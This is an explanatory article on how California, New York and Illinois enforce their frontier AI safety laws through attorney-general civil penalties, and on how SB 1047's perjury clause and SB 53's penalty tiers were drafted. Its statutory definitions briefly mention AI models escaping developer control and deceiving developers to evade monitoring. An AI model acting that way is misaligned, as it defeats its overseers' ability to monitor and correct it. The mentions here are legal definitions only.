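# Why frontier AI safety laws in the United States are enforced by civil penalties and attorneys general

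## Who can enforce a safety law, and what the frontier AI laws chose

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Three American states have one: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws work mainly through disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares them, lists their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document stating how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models.

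A large developer that breaks one of these laws faces a civil penalty, which is money a court orders it to pay the state without a criminal conviction. Only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty, apart from a small exception in New York and Illinois. The laws create no new crime and give the general public no right to sue over a breach. Legislatures had other enforcement tools available, and at least one appeared in an earlier bill.

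### Four ways to enforce a duty

If a law requires a company to report a serious accident within 15 days and the company does not, the consequences depend on whom the legislature has put in charge of enforcement.

If a law makes failure to report a crime, a public prosecutor, in most state cases a county district attorney, decides whether to bring charges. The prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in American law, and those elements usually include what the accused knew or intended. An executive who forgot to report may therefore be innocent if the crime is wilful concealment. A court can fine a convicted company, and the fine goes to the government. Only people can be imprisoned, so prison is a threat only where the prosecutor can tie the offence to a particular person.

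A legislature can instead let a public lawyer sue for a civil penalty. The lawyer must then show that the breach is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. California's Evidence Code makes this the default in civil cases, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no other standard for penalty suits. Mental state matters only as far as the statute says so. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law even if it did not mean to deceive, unless the statement was both honest and reasonable. No one has to have been harmed. The company pays the penalty, and the government keeps the money. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts penalties into a compliance-payment fund that carries the attorney general's name.

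An agency with its own penalty power can penalize a company without suing it. The agency notifies the company, holds a hearing and orders payment. The company can then ask a court to review the order, but the court will usually accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. This process is quicker than a lawsuit, but it makes the agency both accuser and judge, at least initially. The money again goes to the government, often to cover the cost of running the scheme.

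The last option is a private right of action, in which a statute lets private people sue over breaches of it without an official's approval. They must prove the breach by a preponderance of the evidence. Usually they must also prove that it injured them, which a public lawyer seeking a penalty often doesn't have to do. If they win, the company pays them damages and, under many statutes, their legal fees.

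Legislatures mix these forms. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, a consumer protection statute, lets private people sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026). The party who sues also does not always keep the money. The spring 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have had the attorney general bring the case and allowed the court to award damages to "persons aggrieved". The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the first version of the state's frontier AI law, would have let the attorney general recover a penalty for retaliation against an employee and give the money to that employee.

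### What an attorney general does

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies in the state's name. In California, the attorney general heads the Department of Justice and is in charge of nearly all legal matters in which the state has an interest, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024* (2024). The same office supervises charitable trusts and enforces antitrust law, so its lawyers have much other work besides frontier AI cases. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so the governor who signs a safety law does not choose who enforces it.

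Attorneys general can decide whether to sue under these laws. An early version of SB 1047 provided that the attorney general "shall commence" a civil action on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. Amendments in spring 2024 changed this to "may bring". New York's final act also uses "may", and the California and Illinois acts do not require the attorney general to pursue a known breach.

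An attorney general can gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. The main tool is the subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas during an investigation. New York's Executive Law gives that state's attorney general a similar power when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. If a company objects, a judge decides whether it must comply. Many investigations end in a settlement, so their evidence is never tested at trial.

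These general powers matter more here because the frontier laws give the attorney general little information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, and must keep the redacted information for five years. New York's first draft would have given the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such clause, and neither does SB 53. An attorney general who wants the redacted passages will presumably need a subpoena.

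The states also differ in who receives accident reports. Developers in California send them to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty under the act to forward them to the attorney general. In New York, they go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which only has to consider forwarding them. Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

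### What the laws require

The three acts share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer develops such models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

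Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These cover catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid them to retaliate against safety staff who report dangers, but New York's final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly independent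 audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most significant departure from the other two laws.

The penalty clauses are narrower than the duties. They cover missing or deficient documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, a developer's failure to follow its own framework and, in Illinois, skipped audits. They also apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still report critical safety incidents, but if it fails to, none of the three attorneys general can use these clauses against it.

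### Who may act under each law

Under California's act, a civil action for the penalty may be "brought only by the Attorney General", and Illinois's act uses the word "exclusively". New York's act provides that the attorney general may sue, without specifying that only the attorney general may, and states that nothing in it creates a private right of action. Illinois's act includes the same disclaimer, but California's does not, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini observes. California's act therefore reserves the penalty to the attorney general without expressly ruling out every other kind of suit.

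California also lets one group of private people sue. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue their employer over retaliation, ask for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) and recover legal fees. The standards of proof favour the employee, who has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that protected reporting contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

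The exception to the attorney general's exclusive enforcement power covers filings and fees. Large developers in New York and Illinois must file a disclosure statement giving their owners and contact details, and must pay a share of the cost of running the law. If they fail to file, leave false information uncorrected or do not pay, the responsible agency can hold a hearing and impose a penalty itself, at $1,000 a day for the filing failures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. That seems right for rulemaking, but the law gives the department only limited power to impose penalties. The attorney general must still go to court to penalize a developer that hides a critical safety incident.

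Each act states that its duties add to existing ones and do not limit existing remedies. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence where the ordinary rules allow it, and a prosecutor can still charge fraud.

### The sequence of bills

- **February to September 2024.** California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm as well as to disclose them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
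- **September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.
- **December 2025 to March 2026.** New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, on condition of a chapter amendment, a change agreed between governor and legislature and enacted afterwards. She signed that amendment, which replaced the act's text almost entirely, on 27 March 2026.
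- **July 2026.** Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Capitol News Illinois (2026) pictured the signing event on 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date of signature as 7 July.

As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

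### Which clauses the legislatures removed

The claim that legislators dropped criminal penalties and private lawsuits while drafting the three acts is about half right for the bills whose drafts are easiest to trace.

SB 1047 did lose a criminal clause, but the bill's enforcement scheme was otherwise civil. The draft of 3 July 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, the crime of wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false. Nathan Calvin, who was counsel at an organisation that backed the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments eliminated the perjury penalty. That penalty had applied only to lies in the certificate. A developer that trained a model without the required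 precautions already faced a civil penalty, and an early print of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* already provided for the attorney general to recover it.

A law firm's note on JD Supra described the attorney general's authority to enforce SB 1047, as introduced, as exclusive. The July draft also let the state's Labor Commissioner sue to enforce the employee protections. New York's first draft likewise relied on the attorney general. Both drafts let employees who suffered retaliation ask a court for an injunction, but neither gave the general public a private right of action. New York removed the employees' right, which was much narrower than a general right to sue, along with the rest of its whistleblower section before the bill reached the governor.

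If legislators deleted a clause, there is a dated amendment, and often a letter or statement from whoever wanted the change. If nobody proposed the clause, there may be no record of a decision, and any account of the motive is an inference. SB 53 and the Illinois bill also need to be checked against their earlier drafts, because the final texts don't show whether the drafters cut a clause or never wrote it.

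## California's SB 1047 and the removal of its perjury clause

The legislature amended SB 1047 at least nine times between its introduction on 7 February 2024 and its passage in late August, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. The perjury clause, the bill's only criminal sanction, remained in the bill until the August amendments. Opponents described the clause as a threat to jail people for building AI, which Wiener called false.

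### What companies had to certify

The bill applied to "covered models", defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the later laws use. That threshold was about ten times the computing power any existing model had needed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). By June 2024, the bill covered only models whose computing power also cost more than $100 million.

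Under the March draft, a developer had to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. One such capability was helping someone make a chemical weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and explain its basis. The certificate went to the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator the bill would have set up inside the state's Department of Technology.

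A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It then had to certify compliance every year. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) expected most developers to face these requirements, because they would be unable to rule out danger in a model that did not yet exist.

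The 16 April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional by changing "shall" to "may". Developers that claimed the exemption still had to certify their reasons under penalty of perjury. The draft did not specify who had to sign that certificate, but the annual certificate had to be "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

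In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption. The committee thought it made little sense to excuse some very large models from a bill that treated size as a sign of risk. This changed what the perjury clause covered, because no one would have to swear that an untrained model was harmless. Developers still had to certify compliance every year and within 30 days of first releasing a model. The annual certificate had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and of the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed.

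Some of what the officer certified remained a matter of judgement. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an officer who certified compliance was vouching for the protocol's quality as well as its existence.

### Penalties tied to the cost of the model

The April draft allowed the attorney general to sue for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. This cost was easier to calculate and probably smaller, since it left out data and other development costs.

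The maximum penalty would have risen with the cost of training, unlike a fixed cap. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, it would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, it would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The attorney general could also ask for court orders, which in the April draft included the full shutdown of a model and the deletion of its weights. A court could grant an injunction or a deletion order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the draft put no such condition on the civil penalty. A developer without an adequate safety protocol could therefore have owed 10 percent of its development costs even if its model had caused no harm.

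The drafts gave the public no right to sue, but the March version required the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability". Those would have been ordinary injury suits, which California law already allowed. The April draft changed the clause to cover actions involving violations of the bill's safety duties, and listed factors for juries to consider, including whether the developer had followed its own protocol. The bill might therefore have helped injured people prove negligence.

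### What perjury requires

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, perjury covers both statements under oath and documents signed under penalty of perjury. A false statement is material if it could have influenced the proceeding or decision it was made for. The signer need not have realised that it was material. A conviction carries two, three or four years in custody, and the court can add a fine of up to $10,000.

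Perjury depends on what the accused actually believed, so someone who sincerely believes a false statement has not committed it. But section 125 of the code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one that the speaker knows to be false.

Suppose a developer's protocol requires it to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The chief technology officer then certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the company followed the protocol.

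- **An honest mistake.** The officer reads the test report and believes it. The test turns out to have been badly designed, and a terrorist uses the model to plan an attack. This is not perjury, because the officer believed the certificate. The harm itself is irrelevant to the charge.
- **A careless certificate.** The officer signs without checking, and it emerges that no one ran the test. If the officer assumed that the safety team had run it as usual, their belief was sincere and they have a defence, however negligent they were. If they knew that they had no idea either way, a prosecutor could use section 125 to argue that they committed perjury.
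- **A knowing lie.** The officer knows that the team skipped the test and certifies that the company followed the protocol. This is perjury even if the model never harms anyone.

In June the bill began to require a description of the officer's checks, which made carelessness harder to conceal. An officer who had checked nothing would have had to either reveal that to the regulator or knowingly lie about their own conduct, and such a lie is much easier to prove than one about the safety of a model.

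The annual certificate exposed few people to perjury charges. Researchers did not sign it, so they could not commit perjury by doing poor or dangerous research. A researcher who knowingly helped an officer lie might have faced charges as an accomplice.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Early opponents of the bill did not emphasize perjury. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing described their arguments at length, and these concerned vague definitions, conflict with federal standards and the difficulty of assessing a model before training it. By June the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, was objecting to "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability".

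Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, went further that month. Its letter, extracted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse of their software. This is wrong, because a failure of foresight is an honest mistake or at worst a negligent one, while perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false or, under section 125, does not know to be true.

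The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". That is correct if the misrepresentation is deliberate. But the same page also said developers would have to certify before training that their models would not provide hazardous capabilities. Even under the March draft, they had to certify this only if they wanted to avoid the precautions.

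Wiener answered both firms in a public letter at the start of July, complaining of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" (Fortune, 2024). Wiener argued that perjury requires an intentional lie, so the clause would not cover good-faith mistakes or wrong predictions about a model. People already accept the same risk, Wiener wrote, when they apply for a driving licence or file a tax return. Wiener added that start-ups had nothing to certify, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

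This answered Y Combinator well, but it did not address certificates signed carelessly. The comparison with tax returns is also inexact. A California taxpayer declares that the return is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief", which protects people who are unsure. SB 1047 contained no such qualification for the annual certificate, although it left the format to the Frontier Model Division, which could presumably have added one.

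Wiener also described the civil side too favourably. His letter said the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The bill at that point required harm or an imminent threat for court orders, but not for the civil penalty. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reported that the firm, in the same 14-page letter, also accused Wiener of making legal claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill, which was a fair accusation regarding the civil penalty.

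### Research and open release

A more careful version of the opponents' case was about vagueness. The commentary *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, asked how developers could swear that their protections against misuse were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about which protections would qualify. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, an opponent named Lengerich, who had talked to Wiener's office early on, accepted that perjury made sense for "retrospective statements" but objected to applying it to forecasts of what a general-purpose technology might do.

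This uncertainty would have made convictions harder. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an officer did not believe the forecast, and disagreement among experts makes sincere belief more plausible. Lengerich's complaint was also about certificates given before training, which the June amendments abolished. But an officer who does not expect to be convicted may still fear an investigation. A company might delay a release or pay for more legal advice because one of its executives had to swear to a standard that no court had yet interpreted. None of the opponents quoted here offered evidence of how large this effect would be, and they probably could not have done so before the law existed.

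The fear was strongest about open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for some modified copies as well as the original. An officer of such a company would have had to certify that the company had taken reasonable measures against dangerous changes made by outsiders.

Under the bill, a person who further trained, or fine-tuned, someone else's model became legally responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the smallest covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. OpenAI reported that its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted whether any developer could guarantee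 safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. Its amendments let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027 and limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

By early August the opposition included academics and members of Congress as well as investors. Pirate Wires listed criminal penalties among the critics' complaints, along with the "kill switch" provision and the new agency. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter that liability would lead developers to stop releasing models openly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill was meant in part to protect start-ups and open-source developers. Lofgren objected to liability in general, so deleting the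 perjury clause could not have answered her objection.

### What changed in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August to approve the bill with amendments. The amended text appeared on 19 August. Calvin summarised the changes for one of the bill's sponsors.

The amendments turned the "certification" into a "statement of compliance" and deleted the words "under penalty of perjury". The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign the document every year, and it still had to describe the risks and the officer's checks. It now went to the attorney general instead of the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments abolished. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the Division's most important tasks, including setting the computing threshold and issuing safety guidance, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

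The amendments also limited the compute-based penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This shifted the penalties for poor precautions towards cases where something had already gone wrong. The amendments replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard of conduct with "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. The attorney general could still ask for an injunction, but the bill no longer listed shutdown and deletion as remedies.

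Before these August changes, an officer who knowingly lied to the state about compliance risked prison, and the company risked a civil penalty. Together, the changes removed both penalties from the bill for lies that caused no harm and no imminent danger. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to correct the statement, and existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied, as Calvin pointed out.

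The final bill was stricter with auditors in this respect. It required yearly independent audits and prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. An auditor who broke that rule could owe a civil penalty even if no one had been harmed.

### Who asked for the changes

Calvin's overview says several of the amendments responded to what unnamed stakeholders wanted. It links the narrower penalties to concerns about premature enforcement, and the elimination of the Division to concerns about "excessive institutional overhead". It gives no reason for removing the perjury clause and doesn't mention that anyone requested it.

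The AI developer Anthropic made the most detailed request. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. The letter's main demands were to narrow enforcement before harm occurs and to abolish the Frontier Model Division. In a later list of "minor changes", which also covered testing procedures and reporting deadlines, Anthropic asked the legislature to remove criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" as "not essential to achieving the primary objectives of the legislation".

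Anthropic got much of what it wanted, but not everything:

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after August |
|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Compute-based penalties only for actual harm or imminent threats |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included |
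| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main tasks moved to another agency |
| Remove criminal penalties and the term "perjury" | Removed |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |

The legislature narrowed the bill's penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to publish a protocol or made materially false statements about one, even if no one was hurt. The amended bill allowed no compute-based penalty in those cases. SB 53 later made these two violations the core of its penalty clause.

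Anthropic's later statements also suggest that perjury was not a priority for it. In an August letter about the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote that one of its central concerns had been the Division's prescriptive guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm occurred. It complained that parts of this approach survived in the auditing rules and in the role of the Government Operations Agency. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

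The removal of the perjury clause therefore can't be credited to Anthropic alone. Anthropic asked for the deletion three weeks before it happened, in a letter to the chair of the committee that approved it. But the Chamber of Commerce, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had all attacked the clause earlier, and Wiener had promised in June to restructure the enforcement scheme with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. No source here gives Wiener's reason for dropping the clause. A plausible explanation is that he conceded little by doing so. He had argued that the clause affected only deliberate liars, whom existing law could often reach anyway, and it gave opponents their most alarming argument against the bill.

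### Whether the crime made the bill harder to pass

Creating a crime can make a bill harder to pass in California, because both houses have a public safety committee that handles criminal law, and a referral there adds a hearing at which the bill can fail. SB 1047 never went to either committee. The Senate referred it to its committees on judiciary, governmental organization and appropriations, and the Assembly referred it to its committees on privacy, judiciary and appropriations.

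The perjury clause added standard language about costs to the bill. California's constitution requires the state to reimburse local agencies for certain costs that it imposes on them, and county prosecutors bring perjury cases. The legislative counsel therefore noted in the digest that the April draft, by expanding the crime of perjury, would "impose a state-mandated local program". Costs that arise from a new crime are exempt from the reimbursement rule, and the draft invoked this exemption and provided for no payment. The bill still needed only a simple majority, and it would have had to go through the appropriations committees even without the clause because it set up a new state agency.

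The early votes do not suggest that the clause hurt the bill either. Five committees approved the bill before August, with one vote against in total, and the full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Opposition grew later and continued after the clause was removed. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. In a 19 August letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the legislature with adding flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

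### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's strict standards applied even to basic functions if a large model performed them, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and warned that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

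In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the bill's enforcement provisions, including the compute-based penalties and the attorney general's role. The perjury clause had already been removed. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

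## California's SB 53 and the one-million-dollar penalty

Wiener's second bill never included a criminal sanction. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes official digests of the bill's successive versions, and none of those that deal with AI developers mentions a new or expanded crime. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) also listed no local mandate in the final bill, whereas SB 1047's perjury clause had been flagged as creating one. SB 53 did not require officers to certify compliance, so there was no statement for anyone to swear to.

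No version of SB 53 gave the general public a right to sue. The first draft with a civil penalty let only the attorney general seek it. During 2025 the legislature changed the size of the penalty, the failures it covered and which employees could sue over retaliation.

### From whistleblowers to transparency

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, before the bill had a penalty clause. That version would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academic researchers, and protected AI developers' employees who reported a "critical risk", such as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. Employees who won a retaliation case could recover their legal fees. Until July, these private lawsuits were the bill's only enforcement tool.

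The idea for the transparency duties came from a group of experts that Newsom convened in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published on 17 June 2025 and did not endorse any bill.

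The group described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would choose their own safety measures, but they would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check them. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It recommended four things that Wiener later used:

- publication of safety practices and risk assessments
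- mandatory incident reports from developers, with voluntary reports from users
- evaluation by independent third parties
- protection for whistleblowers who report dangers in good faith, even if no one has broken a law

The group wrote more about incentives than about punishment. In passages the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in July, it argued that if companies had to disclose their safety measures and let others verify them, lapses would be visible and companies would compete to be safer. It said verification might also reduce their liability "compared to the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation". The group warned that disclosure alone was not enough, because developers did not fully understand the risks of their own models.

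Wiener more likely took the civil penalty, and the choice of the attorney general to enforce it, from SB 1047 than from the report. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, sent legislators a letter tracing parts of the bill to passages in the report: the safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and flexible definition of a large developer. The letter cited no passage for the penalty or for its enforcement by the attorney general.

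### The July draft and its penalty tiers

Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties on 8 July. He presented them in a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. He ended one social media post about the amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He meant that the bill, unlike SB 1047, would not make developers liable for harm caused by their models, though they could still owe a penalty for failing to publish or report.

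Leaving out criminal penalties changed the opponents' arguments. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the industry no longer warned of jail but complained, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. No source here gives Wiener's reason for omitting criminal penalties, but opponents had just used one against him.

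The 8 July draft set one maximum penalty for ordinary violations and another for wilful or reckless ones, but left the amounts blank. Eight days later, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly privacy committee replaced the blanks with tiers based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. In September the legislature replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million.

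| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the bill again for a hearing on 11 September, listed this change as a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is correct, but only for the last row. The maximum for a first knowing and dangerous violation stayed the same, and the maximum for an innocent mistake rose a hundredfold. The change also removed the 30 days a developer had to correct the mistake if it accidentally published a document late.

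### What the state can punish

The enacted clause covers four kinds of failure.

A developer can owe a penalty if it does not publish or transmit a document that complies with the act. The required documents include the safety framework, a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a summary of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A framework that omitted a required subject, such as how the developer protects its model weights from theft, would presumably not comply.

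The clause also covers false or misleading statements, unreported critical safety incidents, and a developer's breach of its own framework. The last of these makes a company's promises legally binding. But the act sets no minimum standard for those promises, so the attorney general has little to enforce against a company that commits itself to very little or in very vague terms.

The July amendments had partly addressed this problem. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked every year whether each developer was following its protocol and reported any passage too unclear to check. The legislature later removed the audits.

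The penalty amount depends on "the severity of the violation", but the act does not define severity. The attorney general could argue that the two factors in the July tiers, knowledge and danger, should still count. The maximum applies to each violation, so a developer that skipped three quarterly summaries might owe up to $3 million. It is less clear how a court would count violations if a company ignored one part of its framework for a year.

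The Assembly committee called SB 53's final penalty clause "much more lenient" than the one in SB 1047. Its maximum is lower than SB 1047's, which was tied to the cost of training. But the final SB 1047 reserved those penalties for harm or imminent threats, while SB 53 lets the attorney general act against a missing framework or a misleading statement even if it has hurt no one.

SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish, to report, to be truthful or to follow their frameworks, rather than for causing a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, calculated that the maximum penalty came to $20,000 per life for an event that killed or injured 50 people. That calculation treats the penalty as the price of the catastrophe, but the victims' families could still bring ordinary injury suits.

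### What the attorney general lost

The July draft gave the attorney general more than the right to sue. The office would have received incident reports from developers and summaries of findings from auditors, and from 2027 it could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation.

The September amendments sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. They also made the Department of Technology responsible for the definition, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In July, the Assembly committee had asked whether the attorney general was the right official to respond quickly to an imminent threat. That concern is a good reason to send urgent reports elsewhere, but it does not explain why the attorney general should not also receive them.

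Cost may have been a consideration. When its duties under the bill still included reviewing incident reports, the attorney general's department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said that it could not absorb the cost. For the amended bill, the California Legislature (2025) estimated that enforcement staff would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, if the department hired any. After the amendments, the attorney general could still seek penalties but had lost two of the main ways of learning when to do so.

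### Who asked for the September changes

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which costly bills may go to a full vote, released SB 53 on 29 August without the audits. Most of the other changes followed on 5 September, a week before the end of the session.

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave what he called technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". In December, the newspaper reported that the Senate Rules Committee had since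 released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The letters are therefore the best evidence of who wanted what. The most detailed came from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. Its position was "oppose unless amended", meaning it might drop its opposition if Wiener made the changes it wanted.

In July, the coalition asked for 60 days to correct any violation and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The September amendments made neither change and removed the 30-day period that the committee had added. The coalition then complained that the bill imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". Its July and September letters, as the committee printed them, contain no request to remove the $10 million tier.

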